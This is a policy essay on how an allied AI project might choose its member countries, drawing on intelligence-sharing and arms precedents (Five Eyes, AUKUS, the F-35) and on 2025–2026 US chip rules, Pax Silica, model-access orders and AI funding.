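Governments that share intelligence and build weapons together have long had to judge how well other countries keep secrets. Their experience is the best available evidence on how an allied AI project might choose its members, but it is an imperfect guide because most of the secrets they protected belonged to governments, while most AI secrets belong to companies.

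### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes began with two members. On 5 March 1946 the United States and Britain signed a secret agreement, now known as UKUSA, to keep sharing signals intelligence, obtained by intercepting and decoding foreign communications. During the Second World War the US Army and Navy had also worked with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, an online archive from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

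The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) provides for unusually broad sharing. Under its text, which officials were revising in 1955 and 1956, each side gives the other everything it intercepts, decodes or translates unless both agree to an exception. Either side may withhold a method or technique, but it must notify the other and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance. A country that joined on these terms would get nearly everything by default, so existing members would have to trust it with intelligence they had not yet collected.

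Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in under British sponsorship. They were not parties to the agreement, but the founders did not treat them as outsiders. Britain kept the United States informed of its dealings with them, and the United States approached Australia and New Zealand only through Britain or with British approval. Britain required all three to give an "unequivocal acceptance" of common security regulations and would work with them only as long as they complied.

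No other Commonwealth country got these terms. In 1955 the Commonwealth also included India, Pakistan, Ceylon and South Africa, and Britain had agreed to consult the United States before starting similar work with any of them. The agreement gives no reason for leaving them out, but the three countries it lists are the ones the NSA names as wartime partners. India was left out even though it was a democracy.

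Even wartime partners waited years to join the UKUSA agreement. According to the NSA, it was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The NSA's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) records part of the process. Officials met in Melbourne in September 1953, the American intelligence board ratified the results that winter, and its members were still voting on the detailed terms in spring 1955. A covering memo to them stated that the latest draft of the security regulations met American requirements. The British also proposed that the newcomers, apparently Australia and New Zealand, sign only the annex about their own work, and that London merely inform them of the appendix that set the general terms.

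The way New Zealand joined allied signals intelligence is a useful precedent for small countries. Filer (2019) recounts in *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* that the country's wartime signals organisation was small but very active, and closed abruptly after the Allied victory. New Zealand later shared a centre in Melbourne, where British, Australian and New Zealand staff worked together and Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, controlled technical matters. An AI project could likewise bring a small country's researchers into a shared, guarded laboratory without putting any secrets on that country's territory.

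Every country outside the United States and the Commonwealth is a "third party". Neither founder may work with one on signals intelligence, or even reveal that the agreement exists, without the other's consent. The founders have still built many looser partnerships. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a "Nine Eyes" group, which adds Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and a "Fourteen Eyes" group, which also includes Germany, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. These countries get selected material and normally may not pass it on unless the supplier agrees. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes this restriction, known as the third party rule, as an obstacle to oversight and accountability.

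The US House Armed Services Committee (2021) called for the Five Eyes to "expand the circle of trust to other like-minded democracies", naming South Korea, Japan, India and Germany. But it ordered only a report, due in May 2022, on the benefits and risks of adding them, any technical barriers, and how to bring each country in safely. The proposal's sponsor, Ruben Gallego, argued in Defense One's *‘Nine Eyes’?* (2021) that South Korea probably had better intelligence sources in China than the United States did, and that admitting the Asian countries would warn Beijing.

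None of the four has joined. One likely reason is that the United States can get much of what it wants from them without admitting them. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, expected new partnerships to develop alongside an unchanged Five Eyes. Dustin Carmack, a former chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, told Defense One that Washington was already sharing more with Indo-Pacific countries. He favoured expansion but said officials would have to check whether each newcomer could protect the group's sources and methods.

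Admitting a country would also mean giving it up as an intelligence target. The 1946 UKUSA agreement covers the communications of foreign countries, which it defines as all countries except the United States and the Commonwealth. According to Newsday, it included a promise not to spy on each other. If Germany joined on the same terms, the NSA would presumably have to stop intercepting its communications.

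Gallego suspected that some opponents were simply xenophobic about sharing with "largely Asian, non-Anglo nations". This suspicion is hard to test because the five members share a language, a legal tradition, much of their ancestry and eighty years of security practice. Any of these could explain why the membership has not changed.

Japan's case suggests that security practice is at least part of the explanation. Its law creating security clearances for sensitive economic information took effect only in May 2025. In July 2026 Japan was launching its first centralised intelligence body since the Second World War, which supporters considered overdue because of the country's many security weaknesses (Yeung and Asada 2026, *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII. Here’s why*). Martin (2026), in *The Implications of Japan’s New National Intelligence Bureau*, regards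 the launch as an important early step that could lead to closer cooperation with the United States. MacAskill's plan would nevertheless let Japan host data centres and hold part of the encrypted weights from the start.

### AUKUS Pillar II

Australia, Britain and the United States, all members of the Five Eyes, announced the AUKUS pact in September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the three countries work together on advanced technologies, including AI, autonomous systems and quantum technology, and other countries may take part in this work.

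In April 2024 the three AUKUS defence ministers published criteria for choosing partners. Defense Daily lists them as technological innovation, financing, industrial strength, the ability to protect sensitive information, and the effect on peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific. The ministers wanted "like-minded" partners but did not make democracy a separate criterion. They set no minimum standards, so a rejected country could not easily tell why it was rejected.

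Japan was the first candidate. The US ambassador in Tokyo, Rahm Emanuel, wrote that it was "about to become the first additional Pillar II partner". The ministers said only that they were "considering cooperation", and any work with Japan would go ahead "project by project", according to InnovationAus. The Washington Times (2024) reported that by September 2024 the three governments were exploring with Japan how to make their autonomous naval systems work together, and were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about other work. A senior US defence official told DefenseScoop that Japan was joining one project.

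AUKUS still has only three members in late 2026, and none of the four candidates has a general right to take part in Pillar II. The founders announced the first "signature project" on 30 May 2026, almost five years after launching the pact. The project will develop payloads and supporting systems for the three countries' underwater drones, and the Australian Department of Defence expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

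US arms export controls made it hard even for the founders to share technology with each other. Congress agreed to exempt Australia and Britain only if their own controls were comparable to the American ones, and Australia tightened its law to qualify.

The exemption took effect in September 2024. It applies only to companies and agencies that the governments have approved, and it excludes some sensitive technologies, including many related to missiles and nuclear propulsion. Britain and Australia, which had shared signals intelligence with the United States since the 1940s, thus waited three years for a partial exemption. Canada has long had its own exemption, but Japan, South Korea and New Zealand have no comparable exemption.

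### The F-35 and the removal of Turkey

In the F-35 fighter programme, a country's status depended openly on money. Eight countries joined the United States in paying for the jet's development, and larger payments bought more influence over its design:

| Level | Partners | Contribution to development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | About $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy, the Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million |
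| 3 | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway | $125 million to $175 million each |

All eight countries that paid to help develop the F-35 were already American allies, so what each paid determined only its rank among countries that Washington was willing to arm. In 2009 the Pentagon refused to give any partner, including Britain, the source code for the jet's software. If an AI project followed this example, investors would get access to the model and some say in its design, but not its weights.

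Turkey had been in NATO since 1952 and in the F-35 programme since 2002. It planned to buy about 100 of the jets, and Turkish companies made parts for every buyer's jets. But Turkey bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and the United States feared that operating it alongside the F-35 would help Russia learn how to detect the jet. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and the United States announced Turkey's removal from the programme five days later. According to SDQuébec, Washington's position is still that Turkey must get rid of the S-400 before it can have any F-35s.

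Replacing Turkey as a supplier took far longer. The Pentagon had to find other manufacturers for 1,005 parts, some of which only Turkish companies made. Ellen Lord, its head of acquisition, put the one-off cost at $500 million to $600 million and hoped to finish by March 2020. In May 2020, according to UPI (2020), congressional auditors reported that the programme had found new sources for the parts, but that 15 key ones were still being produced too slowly. Turkish factories kept supplying the programme, some under contracts that ran into 2022. Turkey considers its removal illegal and unilateral and has asked for negotiations, according to Daily Sabah, a pro-government Turkish newspaper.

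The United States could keep the F-35s from Turkey because they had never left America. Turkey had formally taken delivery of four, but its pilots were still training on them at an air base in Arizona. The United States could not take back what Turkish engineers had learned. Turkish Aerospace Industries, which had made centre fuselages for the F-35, flew its own fighter, the KAAN, in 2024. It is unclear how much the F-35 work contributed to the KAAN.

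Turkey remained in the F-35 fighter programme after the mass arrests that followed its failed coup in 2016. Its partners removed it in 2019 because its purchase of a Russian air-defence system endangered the aircraft's technology. One case does not prove that coalitions generally behave this way, but an AI project that wants to expel members for repression should write that into its rules, because it cannot count on governments to expel them unprompted.

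### New Zealand after 1985

In September 1986 the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the defence treaty the two countries had signed with Australia in 1951. New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, had barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports. The US Navy would not reveal which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so the ban could have applied to almost any of them. The United States then considered New Zealand "a friend, but not an ally", according to ADST, an American organisation that collects diplomats' recollections.

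Yet New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes. Its signals agency kept working with the other four members and opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989, according to *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. According to an opinion article in The Canberra Times, however, Washington stopped sending New Zealand its intelligence, which probably made up 75 per cent of what the five shared at the time. Both accounts could be right if New Zealand kept exchanging intercepts through the network but lost most of the finished American reports. Relations took decades to recover, and no US warship visited again until 2016.

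Washington could punish New Zealand without expelling it because the two countries had several separate arrangements. A project that granted each membership right separately would have the same option. For example, it could suspend a member's access to the newest models without changing its vote or shares.

### How far the lessons carry to AI

These coalitions trusted their most sensitive material to countries that had kept secrets together for years, and wealth mattered less. Germany and Japan are democracies and much richer than New Zealand, but of the three only New Zealand is in the Five Eyes. The F-35 partners could buy influence only because they were already allies. MacAskill's proposal to admit countries by default departs from this practice, though he reserves data centres and the split model weights for the founders.

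A government's record of keeping secrets is less useful for choosing members of an AI project than of an intelligence alliance. Government agencies produce signals intelligence with vetted staff, and the UKUSA agreement bars each side from passing it to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless the other consents. Frontier AI comes from companies that hire worldwide and sell access to their models. New Zealand's eighty years of handling intercepts are little evidence of how well a commercial data centre in Auckland would protect model weights. The government's record still matters for vetting staff, catching foreign spies and prosecuting leakers, but the project would have to inspect the companies for everything else.

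The AUKUS export exemption may be a better model than the Five Eyes, because each company or agency must be approved separately to use it. If an AI project did the same, a South Korean chipmaker with strong security could receive designs that the project withheld from other South Korean companies, and a careless British laboratory could lose access without Britain losing its membership. This would require many inspectors, and governments might resent foreigners deciding which of their companies to trust.

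Time is also a problem. Australia and New Zealand waited ten years to enter UKUSA, and AUKUS took three years to loosen export rules among close allies. A project that expected to build AGI within five years could not wait for new members to develop the same habits. This supports giving the Five Eyes countries the most sensitive work first, as the Special Competitive Studies Project recommends, and letting the chip suppliers begin with narrower access. It gives weaker support for giving New Zealand more votes than Japan, because members learn far less from having a vote than from having a copy of the weights.

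Removing a member could be much faster or much slower than removing Turkey, depending on what the member held. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers within a day, as happened to foreign governments in June 2026. Expelling a country that supplies chipmaking equipment would be far harder. Other companies could learn to make Turkey's aircraft parts, but the Dutch company ASML has no substitute, so the project could hardly expel the Netherlands. The worst case is a country that hosts a data centre, because it could seize the site before the project had erased the model weights.

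An expelled member would also keep what its researchers had learned. This knowledge loses value quickly as long as rivals are only months behind, because techniques that were secret a year ago may already be widely known. A former member that received nothing new would soon fall behind unless it had enough chips and researchers to continue alone. But a country expelled with a copy of the finished AGI could use it to do the research it was missing.

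## Lines already drawn for AI: chip tiers, Pax Silica and model access

The US government has already sorted foreign countries for AI purposes, but never to choose members of a joint AGI project. In January 2025 it ranked them by how many advanced chips they were allowed to buy. In December 2025 it began signing up partners for Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI. In June 2026 it cut all foreigners off from two of the most capable AI models. A country could do well in one of these decisions and badly in another. Taiwan was a favoured buyer of chips but has not signed Pax Silica, and Britain lost access to the models despite being a member of the Five Eyes.

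### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Companies from 18 favoured partners could buy AI chips with few restrictions. These partners were Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway and ten members of the European Union, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, formed a middle group with caps on their purchases, which included India, Israel and the Gulf monarchies.

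Each middle country could import computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, or twice as much if its government signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Orders below about 1,700 chips did not count towards this limit. A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s in each country by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could also build data centres in the middle countries, but put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of them.

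These caps would have limited a country's AI industry more than its ability to train a single large model. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s need about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than that, according to the December disclosure by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. India could have trained a model with that much computation while staying within its basic cap, if it had the researchers and used its whole allowance for one project.

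According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule also extended export controls to model weights, but not to models themselves. It covered only weights that the developer kept private, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Companies from the 18 favoured partners were largely exempt from the licence requirement, so the 18 are the closest thing to an official American list of places whose companies may hold frontier model weights. The list includes all eight countries that Forethought would make founders alongside the United States, as well as Taiwan, which Forethought leaves out.

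The list did not match America's alliances. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states are in NATO, but the rule put them in the middle group, while Taiwan made the list without a US defence treaty. The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, so US officials probably looked for governments that enforced export controls well, and gave some credit to countries that help make the chips. These are sensible criteria for an AI project too. But the list covered which countries' companies could hold model weights under American rules, not whether their governments should have a vote.

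The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. The European Commission had also objected, because the rule split the EU's single market. An allied project with founders and lesser members would cause the same resentment, and a published ranking would make it worse.

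Chip exports then reverted to licensing rules from 2022 and 2023, which the Commerce Department has since amended. Sellers need a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf monarchies. They generally don't need one for India, Israel, South Korea or Taiwan, unless the buyer is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, treated the Gulf monarchies, India and Israel alike. Licensing also lets officials decide Gulf sales one deal at a time and ask for something in return.

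Even the restrictions on China have loosened. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers case by case. The H200 is better than the H100, which MacAskill's draft treaty would allow to be sold only to members. If the case-by-case policy lasted, the right to buy chips would be worth much less to a prospective member.

### Pax Silica

Signing Pax Silica commits a government to very little. According to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*, the signatories said they intend to pursue joint ventures and investments, protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "countries of concern", and build trusted networks, data centres and AI models. Australian Mining describes the declaration as non-binding, so signing gives a government no right to chips or models that it could lose by breaking its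 commitments.

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Some reports leave out Britain, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) includes it. Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the United Arab Emirates followed two days later. India signed on 20 February during an AI summit in New Delhi. Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the group as "trusted democratic partners", although Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, had joined about five weeks earlier.

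Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed in the spring, bringing the number of signatories to 14. The largest expansion came in the week of the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Greece, Germany and the EU signed on 23 June. The Netherlands, which had taken part since December without signing, also signed that week, despite a dispute with Washington over ASML's sales to China. Kazakhstan and several Latin American countries, including Argentina, Chile and Panama, joined as well.

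The State Department's list of Pax Silica signatories, published on 26 June, had ten newcomers, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Added to the 14 that had already signed, they bring the total to 24, counting the EU as one. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* also gave 24, but Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave 22, which seems to be nine newcomers added to the 13 earlier signatories other than the United States. Italy signed on 31 July, which agrees with the 25 signatories that ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted in August.

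Reports of the summit also give a larger number, 35, which is how many governments signed a separate statement supporting AI development and light regulation. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is worded as softly as the declaration, with signatories that "plan to deepen cooperation" and "seek to foster" private investment.

Taiwan attended the launch as a guest, along with Canada, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The EU has since signed, but Taiwan has not. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, still counts Taiwan as part of the group, presumably because it takes part in the work. Taiwan's disputed statehood is a more likely reason for its absence from the signatories than having too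 little to offer, given its chips.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar, which are deeply hostile to each other, had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". By that criterion, a candidate needs something useful to sell or invest, and its form of government matters little. The group may also be a market for American technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as apparently the front end of a US effort to promote that technology abroad, and a country that can't protect secrets can still be a good customer.

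Pax Silica is therefore weak evidence about whom Washington would trust with model weights. Signing the non-binding declaration gives a government no secrets, so the United States risks little by letting it sign and need not investigate its security first. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, Pax Silica's Chinese-led counterpart. Their dual membership is tolerable in a trade initiative but would be a serious worry in a project that had to keep its research from China. Bean supports Pax Silica but finds few tangible results so far, and reports criticism that it is unfocused and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

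### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which deals more directly with security and treats the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task. It creates five working groups to coordinate the protection of important technologies and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

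| Country | AI Diffusion Rule | Signed Pax Silica | Signed San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Favoured | December 2025 | Yes |
| Israel | Capped | December 2025 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates, Qatar | Capped | January 2026 | Yes |
| India | Capped | February 2026 | Yes |
| Taiwan | Favoured | No, guest at the launch | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Capped | No | No |
| Britain | Favoured | December 2025 | Yes |
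| Netherlands | Favoured | June 2026 | No |
| Canada | Favoured | No, guest at the launch | No |

The ten governments are exactly the first ten that signed Pax Silica. The United States may have started with its earliest partners, or the later ones may not have been ready to commit. Either explanation is more plausible than the idea that American officials assessed each country's security and chose the partners they trusted most, since that would mean they found Qatar safer than Germany or the Netherlands.

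The Chinese government's science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, took the declaration more seriously. Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. That exaggerates the effect of a declaration that does not yet restrict any trade. The working groups could still become important, because a country that shared information about smuggling and prosecuted offenders would build the kind of record that an AI project needs from its members. After a few years, the groups' results would be much better evidence than the list of signatures.

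### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered allied governments, foreign companies and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another company had reported a way around the models' safeguards, and officials feared that foreigners could use the models' hacking abilities. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the restrictions had to stay until the US government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

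Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

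The law firm found both grounds novel as applied here. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. A risk involving China or Russia might justify restrictions on those countries, but it is much harder to see how it justified requiring licences for Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

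On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the order for Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that these companies and agencies were all American. Officials had chosen organisations that run and defend American infrastructure, and once they trusted an organisation, the exemption covered all its employees, including foreigners. A British engineer at an American power company could therefore use the model even though the British government could not.

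The exemptions came during the second Pax Silica summit, when the United States was asking governments to sign up as trusted partners for AI. The new signatories got no access to Mythos 5 in return. A State Department representative, asked about the contrast, told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, and Anthropic began working with the government on giving Mythos 5 to a wider group, including foreign partners. The interruption had lasted 18 days. But according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

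An emergency order is weaker evidence of long-term trust than a treaty would be. Officials had to act quickly on a report about a security flaw, and banning all foreigners was simpler than deciding country by country. But they had time over the next two weeks to make exceptions for allies, and they made them only for American organisations. They also weren't applying the criteria of the other two lists, since every favoured chip buyer and every Pax Silica signatory except the United States lost access to the models.

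Even if a treaty promised every member of an allied project access to its models, a US commerce secretary might still block that access with a letter to the company running them. Members would need a change in American law to protect their access, much as Britain and Australia needed Congress to exempt them from arms export controls under AUKUS.

### "Trusted partners" and the middle powers

Allied governments sought an exception three days after the order, when G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on 15 June. During the opening dinner, representatives of several countries approached Lutnick and suggested a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access to the most advanced American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that the partners could be countries or companies. The allies argued that better models would help them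 defend their computer systems against China and other rivals, but the talks produced no agreement.

If Washington approved whole countries, a careless company in Germany would get the same access as a careful one, but if it approved individual companies, Germany's government would have no assurance that its own agencies or hospitals would qualify. The partners that Lutnick exempted on 26 June were organisations, as were those in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to selected defenders. After the order ended, Anthropic planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios.

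The G7 proposal lost its urgency when the order was lifted. In early July the EU was seeking access to Mythos directly from Anthropic, while EU officials in Washington discussed a wider dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. An official from the United Arab Emirates, which is not in the G7, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. The working groups that ten governments set up in November may give the UAE some say in those controls. But the San Francisco Declaration cannot replace a G7 scheme, because Canada, France, Germany and Italy did not sign it and its stated aim is to protect technology, not to give partners access to models.

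Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had proposed a different answer before the shutdown. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he urged middle powers to form coalitions on particular issues, because each is too weak to bargain alone with a great power. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. His idea resembles the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, but is less detailed.

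The shutdown gave other politicians a reason to take up the idea. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend less on American AI in the longer term.

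So far these governments have mostly hedged. The EU signed Pax Silica during the weeks when it had lost access to Mythos. Australia, Singapore and Britain had signed in December, and Canada has not signed. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding they should join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

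Middle powers have little computing power with which to build their own models. Based on figures from Abecassis and colleagues, even a coalition of every country except the United States and China would start with only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The EU hopes to triple its data centre capacity over the next five to seven years, but has not confirmed how it will pay for its wider technology plans. Until such investments produce competitive models, most middle powers will want access to American ones, and the United States can offer that access without giving them a vote.

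## Does the project need money from foreign governments?

Few middle powers have much computing power to offer, but some have a great deal of money. The argument for giving such a country a seat has three premises:

1. Frontier AI will cost more than American companies, investors and taxpayers will pay.
2. Foreign state funds can cover the difference.
3. They will not pay unless their governments become members or get some other influence over the project.

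If any of these is false, the project has no need to trade votes for money.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the best-known statement of the financial case in a memo to staff, which WIRED published in July 2025. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds. But Amodei wrote in the memo that the Middle East had well over $100 billion to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He wanted purely financial investments and still objected to large AI data centres in the region. The memo is good evidence of what Amodei believed at the time, since he had little reason to tell his staff something so awkward that he didn't believe.

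### What American sources can pay

Sixteen months later, Anthropic raised about as much from the stock market as Amodei had hoped to raise in the Gulf. In November 2026 the company sold $91.6 billion of new shares to the public and another $26.0 billion to seven chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). It expected to keep about $117 billion after fees (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this, so the new money came to about $104 billion. Gulf funds may have bought some of the public shares, but none was among the seven private buyers.

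Anthropic also had ample cash before the sale. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, based on the October prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a figure of $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised since the company began. The two figures may include different kinds of investment. With the proceeds of the sale, Anthropic would have roughly $240 billion to $250 billion.

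Its spending commitments are much larger. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that by early November the company had promised to spend about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. Mowshowitz had counted roughly $800 billion in the October filing and expected the company to need more. Anthropic's cash covers a little over a quarter of the November total.

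But most of these payments are years away. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, so the company could pay that much a year for more than three years without earning anything. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. A full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, which would nearly cover the first year's commitments, though not salaries and other costs.

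Anthropic's revenue could stop growing while its computing bills continue. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion of its seven largest computing contracts, or 70 per cent of their total value. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can usually leave with little or no notice. Some of its investors also depend on the AI boom. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money to rent that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic could lose customers, lenders and investors at the same time.

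Anthropic took money from foreign state funds, so its success does not prove that it could have done without them. Singapore's state fund GIC co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX also invested, according to Institutional Investor. GIC also co-led the $65 billion round in May, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*, and $15 billion of that round came from large cloud companies. State funds therefore supplied at most $80 billion in the two rounds, and probably far less, since many private investors took part. Without that $80 billion, Anthropic would still have about $160 billion, assuming that its business had grown just as fast. That assumption is generous, because money raised early pays for the computing power that later brings in customers.

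An allied project might find it harder than a company to fund itself. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, according to Kahn. A secret project that did the same research and development but sold nothing would spend only a fifth less on computing and have no revenue. Private investors would have little reason to buy its shares, so governments would have to pay for nearly everything.

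The United States could afford to pay for the project alone. MacAskill expects the largest training run alone to cost $1 trillion. If the whole project cost that much and the federal government paid for it over five years, it would spend $200 billion a year, a little under 3 per cent of its annual budget of about $7 trillion. American companies are already spending on this scale. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together that is about half a trillion dollars, although some of it pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

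MacAskill's estimate may also be too high for a single training run, since Kaplan says most of the 2026 Claude models needed little computation. So the claim that American sources can't pay is weak as long as investors remain enthusiastic or Congress is willing to spend. It would be much stronger if AI shares crashed and Congress refused to make up the shortfall.

### What state funds could add

State funds have already invested in three of the leading American AI companies:

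| Fund | Government | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI (part of SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Yes | – | Yes |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | – | – | Yes |
| GIC | Singapore | Yes | – | – |

The Gulf entries come from Semafor and the Singaporean one from Institutional Investor. A dash means only that the source mentions no stake. Humain is an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the other three are investment funds. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that the Qatar Investment Authority bought more Anthropic shares in the May round.

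These investments look small compared with the cost of an AGI project. MGX reportedly has a $49 billion fund and invests about $10 billion a year. The whole fund would cover 4.9 per cent of a $1 trillion project, and a year of its normal investment would cover about 1 per cent.

MGX is only one fund, however, and a fairly new one. The Gulf's state funds together manage more than $4 trillion. If they put 5 per cent of that into the project, they would supply $200 billion, or a fifth of the cost, so Amodei's estimate of what the region could invest seems reasonable. But several governments would have to make the same large bet at once, and their funds already have other plans for most of their money.

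Money is also the easiest contribution to replace. The project cannot replace ASML's lithography machines with another company's, but it can buy the same chips with money from a Californian pension fund as with money from Abu Dhabi. A state fund therefore has even less bargaining power than the replaceable electricity supplier in the Shapley example, unless most competing investors withdraw.

### Shares without control

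These funds have kept investing in AI companies without getting control of them. The usual way to take an investor's money and keep control is to sell shares with few votes or none. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One per share |
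| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company belonging to the co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

The trust's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner, and the general vote elects the other three. The founders have 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so an investor who bought every Class A share could not elect any directors. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company's shares and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but both hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters.

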